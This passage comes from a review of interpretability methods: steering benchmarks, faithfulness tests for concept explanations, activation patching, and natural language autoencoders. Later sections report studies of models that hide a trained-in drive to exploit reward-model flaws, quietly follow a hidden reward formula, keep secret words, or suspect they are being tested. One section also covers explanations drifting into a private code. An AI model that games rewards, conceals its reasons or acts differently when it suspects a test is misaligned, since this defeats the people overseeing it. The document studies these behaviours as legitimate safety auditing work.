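*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Its 500 concepts came from the published labels of SAE features, and GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that contained each concept. The targeted methods learned from 144 examples per concept. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is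 zero.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE feature with the published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The two SAE rows show how much the feature labels matter. Using labelled examples to choose the feature removed about 90% of the SAE's disadvantage in detection. Many dictionaries therefore contained a good detector, but not under the expected label, as with the "coffee" feature that fired on coffins. Choosing a better detector did not improve steering. Counting words in the text also gave an AUC of 0.914, so the detection test may not have required much understanding of the concepts.

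The linear probe was as good as difference of means at detection but much worse at steering. We would expect this from the two-dimensional example, since a probe's direction can include weights that only cancel background variation.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They labelled SAE features with the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature that fired often in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely in others got that label. They dropped rare tags and features with little effect on the output, kept the 50 best pairs of feature and label, and tuned the steering strength for each pair. These features still steered Gemma-2-9B less well than prompting, but on several of the sites they did about as well as LoRA, a form of further training that adjusts a small number of added weights, had done in AxBench.

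The reply shows that some SAE features steer well and that the published labels don't reflect this. It doesn't show that SAEs are good at targeting, because a user who wants a concept outside the best 50 gets nothing. The baselines were also tested on different concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen ran prompting on their new concepts, and its score rose too, possibly because the new labels were simpler. But they took the LoRA score from AxBench, which used harder concepts. To support the claim in their full title, that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", they would also need to run difference of means on their new concepts, such as "baseball".

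*CLaS-Bench* (2026) removes the uncertainty about labels, because a program can easily check which language an answer is in. It steers Llama 3.1 8B towards each of 32 languages, using the same 70 questions in every language, and combines the share of answers in the right language with their relevance. The steering scores quoted at the start, 84.5 for difference of means on the original activations and 42.3 on SAE features, come from this benchmark. Both versions used 10 million tokens per language, so neither had better labels. The SAE version also kept the part of the activation that the SAE couldn't reconstruct, so information lost from the text being steered doesn't explain the gap. The cause is still unclear, but one possibility is that the unreconstructed part can't contribute to a direction made from SAE features. Another is the difference in layers, which Lamsiyah and colleagues give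 as 20 for the original activations and 25 for the SAE.

A probe trained on the same languages scored 48.6, again far below difference of means. Prompting had won easily in AxBench, but in CLaS-Bench it scored 67.7 and lost to difference of means. The prompts may explain part of this reversal, because AxBench had a language model write a detailed prompt for each concept, while CLaS-Bench added a short instruction such as "Respond in German". The short instruction still beat difference of means in six languages, including Tibetan, Georgian and Maltese.

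## Faithfulness to the model's computation

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the computation the model carries out when nobody intervenes. The directions that steered Llama's answers well in CLaS-Bench may not be the ones Llama normally uses to choose a language, because adding a direction could change the answer through a different mechanism.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

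In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. A text generator trained on human-written reasons will probably give sensible-sounding explanations of another model's decisions, but nothing in its training ties them to that model's calculations. If a judge uses such a tool to understand a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome, because the judge will believe it.

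Asking people to rate explanations tests only plausibility, because they would already have to understand the model to judge faithfulness by eye. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works.

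They also advise against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Every explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find some input where it fails. It is more useful to know for which models, tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough.

To measure this, researchers need a rule that turns an explanation back into an output. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, call this rule a surrogate. If φ(x) is the model's output for input x, E(x) the explanation and s the surrogate, then

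faithfulness error = average of d(φ(x), s(E(x))),

where d is a distance between two outputs. The error is zero if the explanation always leads to the model's own output.

An explanation can match a model's outputs with zero error and still not describe how the model computed them. For example, one program can compute x² − 1 by squaring x and subtracting 1, and another by multiplying x − 1 by x + 1. Their outputs are always the same, so we can distinguish the programs only by their intermediate results. Researchers have several ways of examining intermediate results, but the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the tests rely on different assumptions and their results vary between tasks and models.

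### Reconstruction and the model's output

Reconstruction error is the weakest test. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) explains why a small error doesn't guarantee the same predictions. Suppose a classifier's score for an answer is w · x and the reconstruction differs from x by δ. The score then changes by w · δ, which can be large even when δ is small if the weights are large. With w = (0, 50) and δ = (0, −0.04), the squared error is only 0.0016, but the score falls by 2, which divides the odds of that answer by about 7. A large error can also be harmless if it lies in a direction that doesn't affect later layers.

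A stronger test is to replace the activation with its reconstruction, run the rest of the model and compare the outputs. Bhusal and colleagues did this with images that ResNet-34, an image classifier, had labelled correctly, so any new mistake had to come from the reconstruction. With CRAFT, a tool that splits activations into additive concepts, accuracy on images of trains fell to 40%. Their own tool, FACE, kept it at 100% for every class, because its training loss also penalizes changes in the predictions:

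L = ½‖A − A′‖² + λ KL(p‖q).

A and A′ are the original and rebuilt activations. The classifier computes probabilities p from A and q from A′, and KL is a standard measure of how far q departs from p. The absolute differences between the probabilities add up to at most √(2 KL), so if KL is 0.02, they add up to at most 0.2.

Passing this test means that the reconstruction as a whole retains what the rest of the model needs. The test provides little information about the individual features, since a "dictionary" with one feature for each entry of the activation would pass perfectly without explaining anything.

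### Whether the explanation alone leads to the output

Kumar and Ahuja object that such tests feed the reconstruction back into the original model, which then does work that the reader of the explanation never sees. Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), allows only arithmetic that a reader could follow. The score for class i is a weighted sum over the concepts,

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ cᵢₖ,

where cᵢₖ is the strength of concept k in the image and αᵢₖ is its stated importance for the class. If a photograph has strengths of 2 for long ears and 1 for fur, with importances of 0.5 and 3 for "rabbit", the rabbit score is 0.5 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 4. SURF compares these scores with the classifier's scores for every class, then converts both to probabilities and calculates

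error = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|,

the share of the probability that the explanation assigns to different classes from the model.

Since nobody knows the true faithfulness of an ordinary explanation, Kumar and Ahuja built three explanations whose order they knew. The final layer of an image classifier is itself a weighted sum, so its own weights give a perfect explanation. They then randomized the importances, and finally the concepts as well. A good measure should find more error at each step. On ResNet-50, Kumar and Ahuja found these average probability errors:

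| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE's measure | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's measure | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

ICE and ConceptSHAP are earlier tools for finding concepts in image classifiers. Neither tool's faithfulness measure uses the concepts' importances, so making the importances random doesn't change the result. ConceptSHAP's measure also uses a small network trained to rebuild the activation from the concepts, and the completely random explanation scored as the most faithful of the three on this measure.

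Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven tools, each limited to five concepts per class. For every tool except the SAE, the inventors had tested faithfulness with their own measures.

| Tool | Same top class as the model | Probability error |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 99.2% | 0.195 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 |
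| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 |

CRAFT and ConceptSHAP did about as badly as the random explanation, and CDISCO did worse. Five of the seven tools usually agreed with the model on the most likely class, so that agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness.

Kumar and Ahuja apply a strict standard and conclude that none of the tools is faithful. Most of the tools learn each class's concepts only from images of that class, so SURF penalizes them for getting other classes' scores wrong, errors their inventors mostly didn't test for. If faithfulness is a matter of degree, the SAE's explanation might be good enough for some purposes. SURF works only at the final layer, where the model computes a weighted sum. Most safety research concerns earlier layers, where the path to the output isn't linear.

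### Removing a feature

To test a single feature, researchers can remove it and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. As in the coffee example, the result depends on whether they also remove the remainder, or reconstruction error, e. For an SAE with directions D, strengths z and a constant b, the activation is

h = b + Dz + e.

Suppose we change the strengths to z′ and leave the error alone. The new activation is h′ = b + Dz′ + e. Since e = h − b − Dz, this becomes

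h′ = h + D(z′ − z).

Suppose an SAE reconstructs the activation (3, 2, 1) as (3, 1.5, 0), using the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) at strengths 3 and 1.5. The error is (0, 0.5, 1). Setting the first feature to zero changes the activation to (0, 2, 1) if we keep the error and to (0, 1.5, 0) if we drop it. If the output is the sum of the three entries, it falls from 6 to 3 when we keep the error and from 6 to 1.5 when we drop it. Dropping the error therefore gives the feature an effect of 4.5 instead of 3, which overstates it by half.

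Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that even when the error is kept, the edited activation may be one that the model never produces by itself. Kumar and Ahuja raise the same problem for all tests that delete concepts, since a network can behave unpredictably on unnatural activations. They add that setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely, or may remove parts of others. The choice of test can also change which tool looks better. A deletion test had favoured HU-MCD over MCD, but SURF found MCD more faithful once both had more than a few concepts.

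Removal can also have no effect because the feature wasn't active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes an SAE trained on a toy model with known features. The SAE had a closely matching direction for each of 22 features, but two of those directions never fired when their feature was present. In a badly trained SAE, this happened for 17 of the 22. Some of these failures occurred where the toy model stored two features as opposite directions, and researchers could still steer a feature with a direction that never detected it. In GPT-2, one of seven matched features had no effect when removed.

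The most demanding of these tests is a targeted edit, where researchers predict a specific change in behaviour and include controls for other explanations:

- An empty edit, with z′ = z, should leave the output exactly as it was.
- A random edit of the same size should have a much smaller effect.
- The new strength should be one that the feature takes on real texts.
- Behaviour unrelated to the concept should stay the same.

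If the edit passes the test, researchers have good evidence that it causes the predicted change, but it can still work through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

### The patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen with activation patching, in which researchers copy part of an activation from one run of a model into another. If copying from a run about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", the copied part seems to carry the location. To patch along one direction v of length one, they change only the score on v:

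h′ = h + (score in the other run − score in this run) × v.

Their toy network takes a number x, computes the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs the third entry plus twice the second, which equals x. The first entry has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it were not always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

Suppose we now patch from a run with x = 3 into one with x = 1, along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The activations are (3, 0, 3) and (1, 0, 1), and their scores on v differ by 2/√2. Multiplying this by v gives (1, 1, 0), so the patched activation is (2, 1, 1). The output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as when x is 3, although the third entry is still 1. The patch used a difference in the first entry, which normally doesn't affect the output, to change the second entry, which is normally 0. Patching either of these entries alone would not have changed the output.

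Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on the task where one of two named people gives something to the other. They used optimization to find two directions that represent which name came first, one in the neurons of the eighth MLP layer and one in the residual stream. They then split each direction into a part that can affect the output of the model's later weights and a part that can't. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

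| What they patched | Neurons of the MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that can affect the output | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the ignored part | 0% | 13.9% |

Removing the ignored part barely weakens the effect of the direction in the residual stream, as expected of a genuine direction, but it eliminates most of the effect of the direction among the neurons. Copying the entire MLP layer didn't weaken the preference, which also suggests that GPT-2 doesn't store the order of the names in this layer. Such illusions can easily arise here because the layer's 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 entries of the residual stream, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect.

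The same results would arise if the layer actually contained two signals about the names that normally cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a model would then have to contain such a pair. The illusion may also explain why researchers can sometimes change a fact that a model outputs by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

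### Backup routes

A feature that the model uses can also seem unimportant when someone removes it. Suppose two parts of a model both supply "Paris" and the output depends on the stronger one. If they are equally strong, removing either one doesn't change the output, although the model needs at least one of them.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports something similar in language models recalling facts. When researchers disabled one attention layer (a layer that moves information between tokens), another layer's effect increased and partly made up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this self-repair across ordinary text, even when researchers removed single components within a layer. The repair was incomplete and noisy.

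A recent explanation is that no backup switches on at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, had four language models judge statements as true or false and gradually weakened the one or two neurons that contributed most to the verdict. They describe the contribution E of each later component as a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ is 1 in the unedited model, 0 when the main neurons' signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. A component with a negative γ always pushes against the main signal. Suppose that the main neuron adds 5 to the verdict and a later component has own = 0 and γ = −2. The total is 5 − 2 = 3. Removing the main neuron also ends the opposition, so the total falls to 0. The loss is 3, although the neuron itself was adding 5.

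Of the 81 components the researchers tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the main signal. The lines also predicted the results at intermediate strengths that hadn't been used for fitting. However, the researchers had chosen components whose direct effect was on words for truth or falsity, so the proportion may differ on other tasks. In the example, 3 is also a valid answer, because it is the neuron's net effect on the verdict, while 5 is its direct contribution. An explanation should make clear which of the two it gives.

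### Whether feature scores predict the effects of edits

People usually choose features for steering by which ones are active when a behaviour occurs. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested whether this activity predicts the effect of editing a feature. Suppose two entries of an activation are always equal, but the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first entry predicts that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1, but the output doesn't change.

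More data of the same kind may not help. If the second entry, x₂, is zero in every observed activation, the formulas F = x₁ and F = x₁ + 100x₂ fit the data equally well, but only the second predicts that editing x₂ changes F. No statistic based on those observations can show which formula is right. The researchers compared prompts in groups of at most eleven. The activations in such a group can differ along at most ten directions, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions.

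With access to the model, they could calculate the effect of a small edit Δ directly:

α = average of Δ · g,

where g lists how strongly the output responds to each entry of the activation. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, α was typically only 2.8–4.6% as large as the probe suggested. When removing a feature changed the output, g predicted whether it would rise or fall in 91–97% of cases, and the probe in 17–35%. The probe did worse than a coin toss partly because the researchers counted a prediction of no change as wrong. It read only the last token, and many features fired only on earlier ones.

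In one example, Gemma-2-9B had to complete a sentence about the language spoken in Turkey. Removing the feature that a standard selection method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. The researchers picked this example after seeing the results. Their calculation is also reliable only for moderate edits and failed for most features at five times their highest observed strength.

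A correct prediction of an edit's effect doesn't make an explanation faithful, either. In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, g is (0, 2, 1). A small step along the illusory direction therefore changes the output by about 1.41 times the step's size, which is more than a step of the same size along the entry that carries the signal would change it.

### Matching causal claims to evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such evidence using a ladder of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They illustrate it with refusals:

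| Kind of evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Association: activations at a layer predict refusals | A probe can detect refusal at this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The edit affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is the only mechanism, or the edit will work on new jailbreaks |
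| Counterfactual: on one prompt where a jailbreak succeeded, a certain edit would have caused a refusal | A claim about that prompt | The same claim about other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. For example, a paper might show that editing a component changes a behaviour, then call the component "the" circuit for that behaviour. The edit shows that changing the component is enough to change the output, but other components might have the same effect, and the model might produce the behaviour without this one. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", and Joshi and colleagues accept that some authors may use such verbs only by convention. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026)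 found that none of the ten papers in its main audit had a section stating the assumptions their tests need to support a causal claim.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable at present. This seems too pessimistic for simple cases, because researchers can rerun a network on the same prompt with one change and observe the result, which a doctor can't do with a patient. The hard part is deciding which change counts as removing a concept and what else should stay fixed, as the reconstruction error example shows.

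They also question Google DeepMind's proposal to judge tools by their results on proxy tasks. Success on a proxy supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would work equally well on the proxy but fail on the real goal. The "living room" feature, which worked in English but did much worse in French, failed in this way. A company can accept this risk in a message filter if it keeps testing the filter on new messages. A faithful explanation matters more to an auditor who has to predict how a model will behave in situations nobody can test.

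## Explanations in plain sentences as a test of every requirement

Tools that produce explanations in ordinary sentences are the easiest to read, so they are a good test of whether readable tools also have the other properties. The main example is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic published in May 2026 and uses to check new Claude models before release. It turns one activation into a few short paragraphs.

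### From an activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. In the version of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, this takes four steps:

1. The researchers take an activation h from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and scale it to length one.
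2. They insert it into a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation, in the place of one token's embedding.
3. The verbalizer writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens.
4. The reconstructor reads only z and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation.

Training both models makes this loss as small as possible:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones with smaller reconstruction errors more likely. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from its starting point.

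That starting point matters because an untrained copy has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 texts that broke off at a random point and asked what a language model would be thinking about there. They trained the reconstructor to produce the activations at the break from Claude's answers, and the verbalizer to produce the answers from the activations, so the verbalizer's first explanations imitate another model's guesses.

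The researchers measure progress by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / average of ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The FVE was 0.3–0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6–0.8 at the end, so at least a fifth of the variation was still missing. For Gemma-3-27B, getting from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Using an NLA is expensive too, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

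### Whether the text stays readable

The loss doesn't reward readable text, so the two models could lower it by inventing a private code. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. To look for less obvious codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote finished explanations and measured the FVE again. Paraphrasing the explanations, translating them into French or shuffling their bullet points reduced the FVE only slightly, and the reduction didn't grow during training. These changes would have broken a code that relied on exact wording or order. Condensing the explanations to two or three sentences reduced the FVE more, but condensing also removes ordinary content. The tests would miss a code that relied on which names an explanation mentions, since a translation keeps the names.

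The writing did get worse during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues found the same when they trained NLAs on three open models (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026). One text stated that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

Yet the explanations also became more informative. Lek and colleagues gave a judge model only an explanation and asked about the original text. To make sure that the topic alone didn't give the answer away, they repeated the question with the explanation of a similar text that had a different answer, as "Bob lent Alice a book" does for "Alice lent Bob a book". They then calculated

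separation = log (probability of the correct answer with the right explanation / probability with the other one).

This rose from 0.6–1.1 after the summaries to 1.2–2.4 within a few hundred training steps. A value of 1.2 means the right explanation makes the correct answer about 3 times as probable, and 2.4 means 11 times.

### Invented details

An explanation of an activation from the rabbit couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. For each of the four open-model NLAs that Lek and colleagues took from Anthropic's release, more than 75% of the claims in the explanations were contradicted or unsupported by the source text. Some of these claims may still be true of the model, since the text so far may not support even a correct claim about what the model plans to write next.

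Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction shows only that a text identifies an activation, and that a text can do this while describing the activation wrongly. If a verbalizer always wrote "tea" for coffee and "coffee" for tea, the reconstructor would learn to swap them back, and the loss would be zero even though every explanation was false. Only the initial summaries and the penalty for drifting from them tie the words to their usual meanings. Lek and colleagues cite an experiment in which NLAs with different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well, although their explanations differed in plausibility.

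Wrong details can help the reconstructor. For example, one explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention, but the name still pointed towards Korean history. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, the error increased most for true claims, less for related false ones and least for unrelated false ones. This probably explains why themes are more reliable than specifics, since a wrong theme misleads the reconstructor but many wrong names still suggest the right theme. The differences were too noisy to show whether a single claim was true. True claims also recurred more often in the explanations of neighbouring tokens, so the researchers look for repeated themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

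More training doesn't seem to reduce false or unsupported claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in their Claude NLAs, while Lek and colleagues saw unsupported claims increase as reconstruction improved. Their results may differ because they used different models.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a natural language autoencoder (NLA) using a language model that checked the claims in its explanations against the text, rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones. A short final phase of this training made the claims much more accurate but made the NLA less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected into the activations. Using the reward throughout training made the explanations vague. The checker also can't judge claims about what the model intends, which are often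 the ones an auditor cares about.

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. Suppose the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) are equally common. The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of them, but the other two average to zero, so the best guess of length one still has an expected squared error of 2, the same as with no explanation. The usual loss therefore doesn't reward this correct information. In the new task, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise, which "horizontal" helps it do. This change kept much of the gain in usefulness, slowed the growth of unsupported claims and reduced writing errors. It still doesn't check explanations against the text, so it can reward false ones.

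### Editing an explanation to change the model

The direction that turned "rabbit" into "mouse" in about half of Claude Opus 4.6's couplets came from an edited explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", rebuilt an activation from each version and calculated

Δ = activation from the edited text − activation from the original text

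h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. When they replaced the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, instead of adding the difference, Opus 4.6's rhyme didn't change. The same replacement did work in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

These results support the claim that the model plans its rhyme, but they are weaker evidence for the rest of the explanation, because a direction made from the word "mouse" might make the model more likely to mention mice in any poem.

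Another experiment is less open to this objection. The instructions to Opus 4.6 contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation of one token of the formula and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random direction did, although the edit contained no request for them. However, the behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur through Claude's public interface.

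### A score for suspicion of being tested

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used explanations to measure how often Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. For each transcript, they explained 50 random tokens from the model's responses, and a grader flagged the transcript if any of the 50 explanations showed suspicion. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations.

Since nobody can look up what the model really suspected, they changed three things that should affect it:

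- They compared tests with real use. The score was above 5% on 10 of 16 sets of tests, and on seven of these the model never voiced any suspicion. It was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% on ordinary conversations with Claude.
- They steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test, as Anthropic had done with Sonnet 4.5. The score rose and fell as expected on all six sets they tried.
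- They rewrote prompts to look more realistic. The score fell or stayed the same on all 11 sets, although several of the differences were within the noise.

The method also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, a programming assistant. Both were conversations about designing tests, so the grader probably mistook the topic for suspicion. The researchers treat this 4% as an approximate noise floor, but a sample of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. A score of 6% is therefore hard to distinguish from noise.

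Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the score a relative measure because its size depends on an arbitrary rule. If 1% of explanations were flagged independently of each other, the score would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, with 50 tokens per transcript and 63% with 100. A score of 20% therefore has no fixed meaning. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the score was lower than the rate at which its responses openly expressed suspicion. The suspicion took up only a small part of responses that were thousands of tokens long, so a random sample of tokens could easily miss it. The score can show which of two tests arouses more suspicion if both use the same procedure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a linear probe, which needs much less compute, might do this too.

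### Settings that change the explanations

NLAs have settings that affect what they reveal, and reconstruction error is a poor guide to choosing them. Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and tested them throughout training. Every score rose in the first 100 steps. After that, the explanations became worse at revealing when a book was written or how the model had solved a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving.

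An NLA can also save computing time by explaining the average activation over several tokens. The best number of tokens depends on what the user is looking for. When a model was hiding a secret word, explanations mentioned it most often at the start of the model's reply, so averaging over more tokens made it harder to find. In another test, Qwen3-8B invented a result because a tool was broken. Signs of this ran through the whole invented passage, and averaging over more tokens helped until the average covered more than the passage. A user who doesn't know what to look for would have to try averaging over several different numbers of tokens.

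### What the explanations add to an audit

The most direct test of utility was an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the models that score answers during training. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide its reason. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting flaws in reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied the agent's tools:

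| Training data the agent could search | Success without NLAs | Success with NLAs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Below 3%, even with SAEs | 12–15% |
| Pretraining data, including the invented study | High, because a text search found the study | No improvement |
| All training data | Lower than with pretraining data alone, and SAEs didn't help | Higher than without NLAs |

The agent did worse when it had all the data because it mostly searched the later stages of training. NLAs clearly helped when there was no data to search, but at least 85% of those audits still failed. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that the agent found.

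Two choices may have made the task easier than a real audit. First, the researchers used a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias, and NLAs at a later layer didn't mention reward models. Second, they built the NLA from the misaligned model itself, so its weights contained knowledge of the study, and it may have recalled some of that knowledge instead of reading it from the activations. An auditor could also build an NLA from the model being audited, but would not know the best layer.

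*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour, either from the transcript alone or with the help of an interpretability tool. NLAs, SAEs and activation oracles did not improve its predictions. The NLA explanations usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but said that the cause led to the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed it.

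The contrast with the auditing game makes sense, because a planted secret shows up as a concept that the prompt doesn't explain, while the cause of an ordinary mistake can often be read in the prompt. The test covers only behaviours that an edit to the prompt can explain, so NLAs may still help with others.

A stronger model can also be the simpler method that explanations have to beat. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. It was more accurate with explanations of its own activations than with the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B.

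### Putting a question to an activation

An NLA's user can choose the token and the layer but not the topic. LatentQA, which Pan and others introduced in 2024, lets the user choose the topic by asking a question. To create training data, they instructed a model to behave in some way, such as talking like a pirate. A second model then learned to answer questions about this behaviour from the first model's activations.

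Activation oracles extend this training to more kinds of question. Karvonen and colleagues, who developed them, tested an oracle on models trained never to say a secret word. Without any adjustment to the task, it found the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. But it often guessed wrong, and it usually gave an answer even when it had little evidence for one.

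A question can also suggest its own answer. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, and NLA explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give these mentions more weight than an oracle's answer to "Does the model think the user is Russian?", because nothing had prompted the NLA to mention Russian.

Suppose that a model represents 10% of its users as Russian. An oracle answers "yes" for 90% of these users but also for 60% of the others, because the question makes that answer plausible. A "yes" therefore raises the probability that the model represents a user as Russian from 10% to only 14%. If an NLA mentions Russian for 30% of these users and 1% of the others, a mention would raise the probability to 77%. The oracle always gives an answer, but the NLA often doesn't mention Russian, and its user then learns little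 because the probability falls only to 7%.

### Where the answer comes from

The describing model may infer an answer itself even without a leading question. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in three ways.

In the first test, Llama 3.1 8B answered factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, from the text alone, without access to activations. It got 64% right on average, the same as a version trained with LatentQA that read activations. Success on these questions therefore doesn't show that a tool has revealed anything beyond the text.

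Next, they trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations and answered the questions from that reconstruction. On most tasks, this worked about as well as LatentQA. A tool can therefore appear to describe a model's internal reasoning when it is actually recovering the prompt, a problem known as text inversion.

Finally, the researchers taught the target model facts about invented people that the describing model had never seen. When the facts fit the names, for example when a person came from a country where their name is common, the LatentQA model named the right country 72% of the time. This fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts between people, and to zero when the names and answers were made-up words.

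They also reversed the test by training only the describing model on made-up facts about people. That model then gave answers matching those facts in 12–45% of cases, although the target model had not been trained on them. Guessing would explain some of these matches, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but probably not the highest figures.

Activation oracles did somewhat better on a similar test that Karvonen and colleagues built with shuffled facts. They got about 14% right on open models (compared with 5% for untrained models) and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles must have read some of the answers from the activations, because the prompt contained only a name. The low scores are hard to interpret, since the activations may not contain the facts in a form that any tool could read.

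*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently made up details when the researchers pressed for specifics. It attributes many apparent successes to text inversion.

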